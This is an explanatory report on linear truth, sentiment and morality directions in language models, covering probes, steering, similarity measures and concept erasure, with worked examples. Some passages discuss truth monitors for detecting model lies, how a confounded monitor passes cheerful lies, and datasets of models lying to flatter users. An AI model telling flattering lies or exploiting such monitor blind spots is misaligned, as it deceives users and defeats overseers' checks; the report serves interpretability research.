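# Entanglement of truth, sentiment and morality directions in language models

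## What are truth, sentiment and morality directions?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Over the past decade, researchers have found that many properties of a sentence correspond to simple geometric patterns in these lists, including the truth of a statement, the positive or negative tone of a text (its *sentiment*), and the rightness or wrongness of an act. For each of these three properties, researchers have reported a *direction*, a line with examples of one kind towards one end and examples of the opposite kind towards the other. Truth, pleasantness and moral goodness are different things, but a model trained on human writing may not keep them apart. This matters to anyone who wants to detect when a model is lying, or to correct its facts without changing its values.

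### Activations, layers and directions

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. In this report, an *activation* is the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

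An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Single numbers seldom mean anything on their own, but steps between points often do. In older word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector represents the change of gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks generally represent concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The survey also argues that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only once one specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the test data. "The truth direction"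 is therefore shorthand for a direction found in a particular model, at a particular layer, with a particular set of examples.

### Finding a direction and using it

Researchers usually start with two sets of texts, one positive and one negative for the concept, that ideally differ in nothing else. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and average the activations within each set. The *difference of means*, v = μ₊ − μ₋, is the positive average minus the negative one, so it points from the typical negative example to the typical positive one.

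The main alternative is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a tool for studying the role of each layer in a network. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training, most often by logistic regression, adjusts the weights so that the sum is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which needs no labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. They then check whether that direction tracks the concept.

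Write h for an activation, w for a probe's weights, v for a direction and α for a number that sets the strength of an intervention. Then the basic operations are:

- **Reading:** score = w·h. A high score means "positive example".
- **Steering:** replace h with h + αv while the model runs, and see how its output changes.
- **Ablation:** replace h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. This removes whatever part of h lies along v.

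For example, if the activation h is (3, 4) and both w and v are (1, 0), the score is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Concept erasure, a broader family of methods, transforms activations so that no linear probe can recover the concept.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used steering to control the sentiment of text and make it less toxic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that steering is appealing because it usually needs less data than further training and doesn't change the model's weights.

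### The first reported directions

Researchers found sentiment first, in a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind current models. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reports that a single unit in this network tracked the tone of a review. A threshold on that unit's value classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units.

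In 2021, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues reported a moral direction in BERT, an early transformer, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They used embeddings of whole sentences (one vector per sentence) instead of activations at a single token. They put 54 verbs into questions such as "Should I kill?". The verbs ranged from kill, murder and slaughter at one extreme to smile, welcome and congratulate at the other, with neutral verbs in between. Principal component analysis gave a leading direction that explained about 26 per cent of the variation and ran from things one shouldn't do to things one should. Scores along it correlated at 0.78 and 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of two groups of human participants. The scores also depended on context, with "killing time" at 0.4 and "killing people" at −1.0.

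But eating meat scored −0.6, close to eating humans at −0.7, and when the team picked verbs at random, the correlation with human judgement shrank or vanished. A more basic concern is that a direction drawn from the chosen verbs may track pleasantness as much as morality. Murder is both wrong and horrible to read about, and a smile is both kind and pleasant, so these examples alone are not enough to separate the two.

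Other groups had already trained probes for truth, but some of these failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they tracked something only correlated with truth. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark addressed this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used only plain factual claims, including true and false statements about cities ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China") and correct and incorrect translations of Spanish words. In the LLaMA-2 models, activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

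They then shifted the activations at the end of each statement along the direction they had found, and measured how much the model's true-or-false judgment changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from a logistic-regression probe trained on the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the probe was about as good a classifier.

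Two equally accurate directions can differ greatly when some other feature also varies in the data, along a line that is not at right angles to truth. A probe classifies best if that feature cancels out of the score, so training tilts its weights away from the feature and, as a side effect, away from the truth direction. The difference of means is not tilted in this way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that a steering vector is a displacement while a probe's weights are a rule for measuring, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Halving the unit of a coordinate doubles the displacement along it and halves the matching weight.

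*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) extended the sentiment result to transformers in the same month. It used film reviews written from a template, in which the speaker either thought the movie was incredible and enjoyed it or thought it was horrible and hated it. Five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2 small. Adding larger negative multiples of the direction made the continuation of a glowing review steadily more hostile. Ablating the direction removed 76 per cent of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews, which on a two-way choice would reduce a perfect score to 62 per cent.

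Newer evidence suggests that the sentiment direction is only the shared part of how models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each in a positive and a negative version, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average change in representation from negative to positive pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or reader. But removing this shared direction from the difference between an individual positive text and its negative version typically left 83 to 91 per cent of the difference's length. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and reader.

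Researchers have also looked for moral directions in newer models. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted one from short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took the difference of means between 48 admirable acts, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 terrible ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They checked the result against human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, and wrote more test sentences in which moral value varies independently of grammatical correctness or of the price of an object in the scene. This design can separate morality from grammar and price but not from pleasantness, so the doubt about Schramowski's verbs applies here too.

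### Properties that everyday words run together

The experiments depend on distinctions that ordinary usage blurs. One contrasting pair for each:

| Property | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Oslo is in Norway." | "Oslo is in Peru." |
| Assent | "I agree", in reply to the claim that Oslo is in Peru | "I disagree", in reply to the same claim |
| Honesty | "Oslo is in Peru", from a model that internally represents this as true | "Oslo is in Norway", from the same model |
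| Valence | "The soup was delicious." | "The soup was revolting." |
| Moral goodness | "I returned the wallet I found." | "I kept the wallet I found." |

This report distinguishes truthfulness from honesty in the same way as *Representation Engineering*. A truthful output agrees with the facts, while an honest output agrees with what the model believes. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore give an honest output that is false.

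*Assent* is the model's endorsement or rejection of a proposition, including opinions, which may have no fact to match. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) derives assent from statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and reports a single axis for assent and valence together.

*Valence* is the model's representation of how good or bad something is. The tone of a text is one source of valence, but the two are different. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed a valence direction from Qwen3-4B's activations and retrained a sentiment probe on what was left. The probe's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

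A sentence can combine truth, sentiment and morality in any way. "Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century" is true and grim. "Florence Nightingale drowned while rescuing passengers from the Titanic" describes an admirable act but is false, since she had died two years earlier. "I sat up all night with my dying neighbour" is sad but describes a kind act. Experimenters need sentences like these to find out which property a direction follows, and the early datasets contained few of them.

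### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers who call two concepts entangled in a model may mean that the two directions lie close together. This is the *geometric* sense, and the evidence for it is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the directions. A cosine near zero is limited evidence because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions.

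Entanglement can also come from a probe's training data. Suppose a model represents truth and tone on perpendicular axes, with tone varying twice as widely, and a truth probe is trained only on cheerful true statements and gloomy false ones. If the two sets have means of (1, 2) and (−1, −2), with truth as the first coordinate and tone as the second, the difference of means is (2, 4), which points more along tone than along truth. A probe that uses this direction, with zero as the threshold, gives a false but cheerful sentence at (−1, 2) a score of 2×(−1) + 4×2 = 6 and a true but gloomy one at (1, −2) a score of −6, so it misclassifies both. The probe's cosine with the tone axis is 0.89, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model itself mixes the two concepts. Only test sentences that vary truth and tone separately reveal the mistake.

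A truth monitor that tracks positive sentiment instead of truth would pass a cheerful lie and flag accurate bad news. *Representation Engineering* reported a mild real case of a similar error, in which its immorality monitor activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless output, possibly because the phrase often accompanies immoral acts.

In the *causal* sense, one concept is entangled with another if intervening on the first changes the model's behaviour on the second, an effect known as crosstalk. The angle between two directions and their accuracy at reading concepts are not sufficient evidence of this, because directions that read a concept well often steer the model badly. In *Representation Engineering*, logistic regression gave the most accurate direction for utility (how desirable a scenario is), but strengthening or suppressing that direction changed the model's behaviour little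 or not at all. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that reads truth across many domains, but steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse.

A direction can also classify poorly and still affect a model's output. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet it shifted LLaMA-2-13B towards labelling false statements TRUE, with a score of 0.70. Establishing crosstalk therefore requires steering or ablating one concept, measuring the effect on the other, and comparing that effect with the effect of an equally large push in a random direction, since any strong push can disrupt a model.

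Causal entanglement is also the relevant kind for a *belief edit*, a change to a model's weights meant to replace one factual belief with another. The edit might correct the fact but also shift how the model rates unrelated acts or outcomes. Detecting this requires testing the model's moral judgements before and after the edit, because measuring the angle between a truth direction and a moral one beforehand would not reveal it.

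## How can one test whether two directions are separate?

Researchers have four main tests. They can measure the angle between two directions, correlate the scores that the directions give to the same sentences, check whether a probe for one concept also classifies the other, or intervene on one concept and measure the effect on the other. The tests can disagree, and all of them depend on how the researchers computed the directions.

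### A confounded probe, worked through

In the earlier invented model, truth lies at ±1 on one axis and valence at ±2 on a perpendicular one, so the two concepts are separate by construction. A training set can cause trouble even if some true statements in it are unpleasant and some false ones are pleasant. For example, half the statements might be true, with 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones being pleasant.

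The average valence of the true statements is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, so their mean is (1, 1.2). The mean of the false statements is (−1, −1.2). The difference of means is (2, 2.4), and its cosine with the valence axis is 2.4/√(2² + 2.4²) = 0.77. Used as a probe with a threshold of zero, this direction labels a true but unpleasant statement false, because the statement scores 2 × 1 + 2.4 × (−2) = −2.8. It labels a false but pleasant statement true, because that statement scores +2.8. The probe still classifies about 80 per cent of its training set correctly, so these errors are hard to detect from its accuracy there.

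A standard remedy is to take account of how widely the examples spread within each group. Write Δμ for the difference of means and Σ_W for the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the activations vary, and vary together, inside the true group and inside the false group. The covariance-adjusted probe is

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark applied the same correction when their test data resembled their training data. If both groups have normal distributions of the same shape, logistic regression with enough data also finds this direction.

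If random noise with a variance of 0.25 is added to each axis, the variance of truth within a group is 0.25, all of it from the noise. The variance of valence is 2.56 + 0.25 = 2.81, because each group mixes pleasant and unpleasant statements. The adjusted probe is (2/0.25, 2.4/2.81), or about (8, 0.85). It gives the true but unpleasant statement a score of 6.3 and labels it correctly. Valence still affects the probe's accuracy, however. With normally distributed noise, the probe mislabels about 6 per cent of unpleasant truths but less than 1 per cent of pleasant ones. Balanced training data work better than any correction. If half of each group is pleasant, the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies exactly along the truth axis.

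The adjusted probe is not always the safer choice, because it can make geometrically entangled concepts look separate even when the data are balanced. If the data stay balanced but the valence axis is tilted to point along (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the truth axis is 0.6, so the two concepts overlap in the model itself. The difference of means is still (2, 0) and reveals the overlap. The adjusted probe tilts away from valence, to about (5.3, −3.6), and its cosine with the valence axis is only 0.04. A researcher who measured that angle would report two separate concepts. The difference of means avoids this error here, but it can make separate concepts look entangled when the data are lopsided.

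### Cosine similarity

The cosine of the angle between two directions is easy to compute, but it has to be compared with what chance would produce. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Activations don't use all dimensions equally, so the number of effective dimensions can be much smaller than the size of the space. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimated that their data from this model had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. In a space of 100 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable, though it would be far above chance if all 8,192 dimensions were used equally, because the standard deviation would then be 0.011.

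Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction gives a more realistic baseline, because the new direction still reflects the uneven spread of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* when comparing directions they had carried from one model to another. The 95th percentile of the cosines from shuffled labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the concept and the pair of models. Where it was 0.66, a cosine of 0.6 would not be evidence of a shared concept.

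It is also unclear whether the ordinary angle between two directions means anything. The last step of a language model multiplies a vector for the context by a vector for each candidate word. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note that one can stretch the space of context vectors and apply the opposite change to the word vectors, which changes the angles between concepts but leaves every prediction the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine which angles are right. Yao and colleagues generalise this by treating the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

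Park and colleagues then choose a measure of angle on principle. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A *causal inner product* is one that puts all such pairs at right angles. To find one, they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you almost nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to a class of formulas, of which they use the simplest:

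⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The covariance is calculated from the word vectors of the whole vocabulary. Using the formula is equivalent to *whitening* the space (rescaling it until the word vectors vary equally in every direction) and then measuring angles as usual. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular by this measure. Moving the context vector from male towards female also made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

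An exact causal inner product can't test whether a model keeps truth and valence separate. A statement can be true or false whatever its tone, so the two concepts count as causally separable, and this inner product makes such concepts perpendicular by definition. The whitening formula does leave something to measure, but Park and colleagues applied it only to the final context vectors and the word vectors, while most truth probes use activations from the middle layers. It also needs concepts that one can change by swapping a single word, and Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that it is unclear how to define truthfulness this way.

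Their main objection is that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. Using Gemma-2B and the code from a follow-up to Park's paper, they found that words for joy were nearly uncorrelated with the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative scores. They saw the same pattern with nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and with random word vectors that didn't come from a trained model. One should therefore expect a right angle after whitening by default, and not treat it as a discovery about the model.

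In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) object that whitening may also remove real relations between meanings. They compared survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, with the words' positions along matching directions in the models' word vectors. Across scales, the correlation with human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma-3 models. Whitening lowered it by roughly 20 per cent on average. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind, and the overlap between the two directions reflects some of that association.

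This is a good reason to keep the overlap when describing what a model has learned about words, but a weaker one when testing whether the model can tell two properties apart, because human raters also let one quality influence their judgement of another.

### Correlating the scores

One can also score a set of sentences along both directions and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Kozlowski and colleagues treated this correlation separately from the cosine between the directions, since the choice of words alone may make the scores correlate. They found both kinds of association, and many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

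The correlation between two directions' scores depends heavily on the choice of sentences. In the worked example, scores along the exact truth axis and the exact valence axis correlate at 0.52 on the lopsided training set, although the directions are perpendicular and neither is confounded. On a *crossed* set, with equal numbers of pleasant truths, unpleasant truths, pleasant falsehoods and unpleasant falsehoods, the correlation is zero, as it should be for separate directions.

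Marks and Tegmark used a similar design to separate truth from likely wording. For their statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. This is because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. A probe that tracks likely wording would fail on one of the two sets.

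The correlation of scores has a compact formula. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance Σ, Ying and colleagues define the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* as

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Unlike the plain cosine, it gives little weight to dimensions in which activations barely vary. For example, if the second coordinate of the activations never varies, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank all sentences identically. Their Mahalanobis cosine is therefore 1, although their plain cosine is −0.98.

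Park's formula contains the inverse of a covariance matrix and this one contains the matrix itself, because Park and colleagues compare displacements, while Ying and colleagues compare probe weights, which scale the opposite way. A Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the test set. On crossed data, the confounded truth probe (2, 2.4) has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.91 with the valence axis, compared with 0.19 for the adjusted probe. On the lopsided data, even the pure truth axis would have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.52 with the valence axis.

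### Transferring a probe

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on labels for one concept and test it on labels for the other. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

Ying and colleagues ran such tests between datasets of several kinds of true and false statements, including some in which the model lies to please a user. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, so it did not distinguish probes that transferred almost perfectly, such as from definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), from probes that barely transferred, such as from flattering lies to definitions (0.60). In simulations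 with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the plain cosine.

The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the probes trained on each dataset classified it almost perfectly. Any other probe whose scores correlate with theirs on that dataset must therefore classify it well too. The result is strong evidence against using the plain cosine to predict transfer, but it doesn't establish whether two concepts are separate, because transfer is an imperfect test of that.

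In the worked example, before noise is added, the confounded truth probe classifies valence perfectly on crossed data but truth only at chance. A transfer test would suggest that the model has a single axis for both, when the training set is what causes the result. Even the adjusted probe gets an AUROC of 0.62 on valence. Testing a valence probe on truth could miss the problem entirely. A valence probe built from the means of the same lopsided data is (1.2, 4), which labels valence correctly but gets truth right only half the time.

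Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a direction that the two datasets share. In Ying's experiments, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did badly on flattering lies, but a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one. Good transfer also doesn't rule out additional directions that represent only one concept.

### Intervening on one concept and reading out the other

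Only an intervention can establish causal entanglement. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the vector for the word "winter" towards "beautiful" and then asked the model whether it associated winter more with kindness or with cruelty. Each shift was 35 per cent as long as the word's vector, and they then rescaled the shifted vector to its original length. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged over ten pairs of opposites for each scale and over both orders of the two options. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model associate it more with kindness, and such side effects were larger when the cosine similarity between the two directions was higher.

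After steering along a truth direction v, one has to measure valence in a later layer or in the text the model produces to learn about the model. If one instead applies a valence probe w at the steered layer, the new score is w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v). The score changes by α(w·v) whatever the model does next, so the change only reflects the angle between the two directions.

A confounded direction also spoils this test. Steering along (2, 2.4) in the worked example changes valence more than truth, so an observer would see a large effect on tone. That effect comes from pushing partly along the valence axis, so it is not evidence that truth influences valence in the model. It would also be a mistake to conclude that two directions are separate because they are perpendicular at one layer. A later layer may still combine them, for example by giving a discouraging tone to any answer about a claim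 that the model represents as false.

### The best probe is not the best steering direction

The choice between a probe and a difference of means would matter less if both gave roughly the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker's study shows that they don't. It compares a whole range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. A small λ gives a strongly adjusted probe, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. Adding λI also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than dimensions, in which case Σ_W alone has no inverse. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

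The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness data were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with their true and false answers. The sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of each dataset was used to compute the directions and the other half to test them.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction steered truthfulness by the gap in log-likelihood between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For sentiment, they used the odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Otherwise, a direction could score higher merely by disturbing the model more.

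In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe lay near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The difference of means had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. The contrast was greatest in Gemma, where the difference of means steered both truthfulness and sentiment even though its AUROC was not far above chance, at 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

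In a first test on sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. But that test used long extracts from reviews for the probe and only the first 24 words for the steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction lost its advantage in Llama and Gemma and kept a smaller one in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ now had only 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of the difference of means.

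The basic split held with matched texts in all six combinations, and in 59 of 60 combinations across ten layers of each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means didn't steer truthfulness at all. When the researchers rotated activations instead of adding a vector to them, the split also held in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough for a comparison. The 60 combinations are not independent, though, since they come from three models and two datasets.

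The researchers also tested whether directions carry over from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. The difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was less than the probe kept. This is at most a tendency, because nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had fixed beforehand, and the maps fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

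Two directions with a cosine near zero can still have much the same steering effect. Sentiment directions carried into Gemma from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means direction, yet achieved 72 and 70 per cent of its steering effect.

A third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, shows why a random-direction control is useful. On trivia questions where the models' wrong answers had varied from sample to sample, steering towards "unknown" increased abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect increased it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase was specific to the "unknown" direction. On questions where at least one sample had been correct, steering towards "unknown" also turned wrong answers into right ones in 11, 3 and 3 per cent of cases. The random direction did so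 in 6, 6 and 9 per cent, so these corrections are weak evidence that steering recovered knowledge.

The experiments covered no moral concept and didn't test whether steering truthfulness affects sentiment. They are also limited because the probes were computed from a formula rather than trained, and because a larger gap between answers doesn't necessarily change which one the model gives.

### What a sound test needs

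At the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's range, the cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, even though both directions were for the same concept and came from the same examples and layer. If a truth probe can be that far from the truth difference of means, then a low cosine between a truth probe and a sentiment direction is poor evidence that truth and sentiment are separate. A claim of separability based on one estimator applies only to that estimator. A probe is the right tool for finding what one can read from a model, and the difference of means is usually the better starting point for finding what changes its behaviour, but answering one question doesn't settle the other.

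All four tests also take for granted that each concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues note that a substantial share of the literature assumes this to justify its linear tools, without testing it. Within that assumption, a sound test needs several controls:

- Crossed stimuli, with all four combinations of the two concepts equally common. This applies to training as well as testing, since a crossed test set can expose a confounded direction but can't repair it.
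- Held-out data, preferably on new topics and in new sentence forms. The researchers should choose the layer, the estimator and the steering strength on different examples from those they report.
- A baseline for chance: shuffled labels for angles, and random directions with the same side effect for interventions.
- A ceiling to set against that baseline. Two estimates of the same concept from separate halves of the data show how high the similarity could go if the concepts were identical.
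- Both a probe and a difference of means, with the angle, the transfer and the steering effect for each.
- More than one layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axes separating true from false for plain and for negated statements pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and lined up only later.
- For causal claims, a readout from a later layer or from the model's answers, using prompts that resemble the texts from which the direction came.

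## What is left after sentiment is erased?

Erasure is another way to test whether truth and sentiment are separate. Suppose researchers remove from a model's activations everything that a linear probe could use to tell positive texts from negative ones. If a new truth probe still works on what remains, the model does not represent truth purely as a kind of sentiment. If the probe fails, the erasure itself may be the cause, because the standard methods also remove part of any concept that correlates with sentiment in the data.

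### Projecting out one probe after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the simplest method. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes how it works. INLP trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear probe can predict the concept.

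Erasing a concept with INLP can take many rounds. *LEACE* (2023) reports using it to remove parts of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) from single layers of BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, but a probe still did better than always guessing the most common category. With that much of the activation gone, one can't tell whether a change in the model's behaviour comes from losing the concept or from general damage.

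The two-axis example shows how INLP can erase a concept other than its target. Truth lies at ±1 on one axis and valence at ±2 on the other, with a noise variance of 0.25 on each. In these data, 80 per cent of true statements and 20 per cent of false ones are pleasant. The covariance-adjusted probe for valence points along (0.08, 1), close to the valence axis, so projecting it out leaves one dimension that is nearly the truth axis. Because truth predicts valence, the averages of the pleasant and unpleasant statements still differ by 0.86 along that dimension. The second round therefore removes it too, which erases what was left of both concepts.

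### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. It relies on a theorem that applies to any convex loss function, including the one used to train logistic regression. According to the theorem, a constant guess achieves the lowest average loss of any linear predictor if and only if every class has the same average activation. Making the averages equal is therefore enough to defeat every linear probe. Many transformations do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance.

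In general, LEACE whitens the activations, removes the directions that covary with the labels, and reverses the whitening. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ)] v, where w = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here v is the difference of means for the concept, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance of all the activations. Apart from its scale, w is the covariance-adjusted probe from the previous section. LEACE uses w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and v to remove that amount. Ordinary ablation along the difference of means uses v for both. It also makes the averages equal, so it has the same guarantee, but it generally changes the activations more.

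In the BERT experiment, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360. In another test, on short biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting a person's gender to chance, but accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### Erasing valence can remove part of truth

In the two-axis example, the difference of means for valence is v = (1.2, 4), with a truth component of 1.2 because pleasant statements are more often true. The matching probe is w = (0.0205, 0.244). The average true statement, at (1, 1.2), scores 0.313 on this probe, so LEACE subtracts 0.313 × (1.2, 4) and moves that average to (0.62, −0.05). The average false statement moves to (−0.62, 0.05). The gap between the two averages on the truth axis shrinks from 2 to about 1.25.

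A linear truth probe trained afresh on these data classifies about 98 per cent of statements correctly before the erasure and 82 per cent after it. After the erasure, it labels 22 per cent of pleasant truths as false but only 0.1 per cent of unpleasant ones, whereas the adjusted probe did worse on unpleasant truths before the erasure.

If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are pleasant, v is (0, 4), LEACE deletes only the valence axis, and the gap stays at 2. The model is the same in both cases and only the labelled examples differ. A drop in a truth probe's performance after sentiment is erased is therefore weak evidence of entanglement in the model, unless the erasure data were balanced.

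A truth probe that still works after valence is erased shows that truth has some direction of its own, but it doesn't rule out a large geometric overlap between the two. For example, if the data are balanced but the model's valence axis has a cosine of 0.6 with its truth axis, a newly trained truth probe scores about 95 per cent both before and after erasure, because it can use the part of the truth direction at right angles to valence.

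Holstege and colleagues tried to limit the damage with SPLICE, a method that erases one concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. In the lopsided example, it would restore the full difference between the true and false averages but enlarge the noise in the same proportion, so a newly trained probe would still score 82 per cent. More generally, they prove that if two methods delete the same subspace, linear probes retrained without regularisation make identical predictions after either one. SPLICE can still help when the rest of the model stays fixed, because later layers were trained on the original activations and can't adjust to a smaller gap.

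No linear method can erase one concept and preserve the other if both share a single axis. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced its detection from an AUROC of 0.85 to chance, but also raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. For partly overlapping directions with cosine ρ, they calculated that a linear map that deletes one and leaves the other untouched must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95, and at 1 no such map exists.

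### What the linear guarantee leaves out

Two groups can have the same average and still be distributed differently. In the lopsided example, LEACE leaves one dimension, along which most pleasant statements cluster around 0.39 and the rest around −1.56, while most unpleasant ones cluster around −0.39 and the rest around 1.56. Both averages are zero, as the theorem requires, yet guessing "pleasant" whenever the number is positive is right 62 per cent of the time. Some information about valence has therefore survived, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it concerns average loss, not the share of correct guesses.

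The guarantee also holds only for data distributed like the examples used to fit the eraser. Applying the same transformation to a crossed set, where truth and valence are unrelated, gives pleasant statements an average of −0.59 on the truth axis and unpleasant ones +0.59. A linear probe can then recover valence, with its sign reversed.

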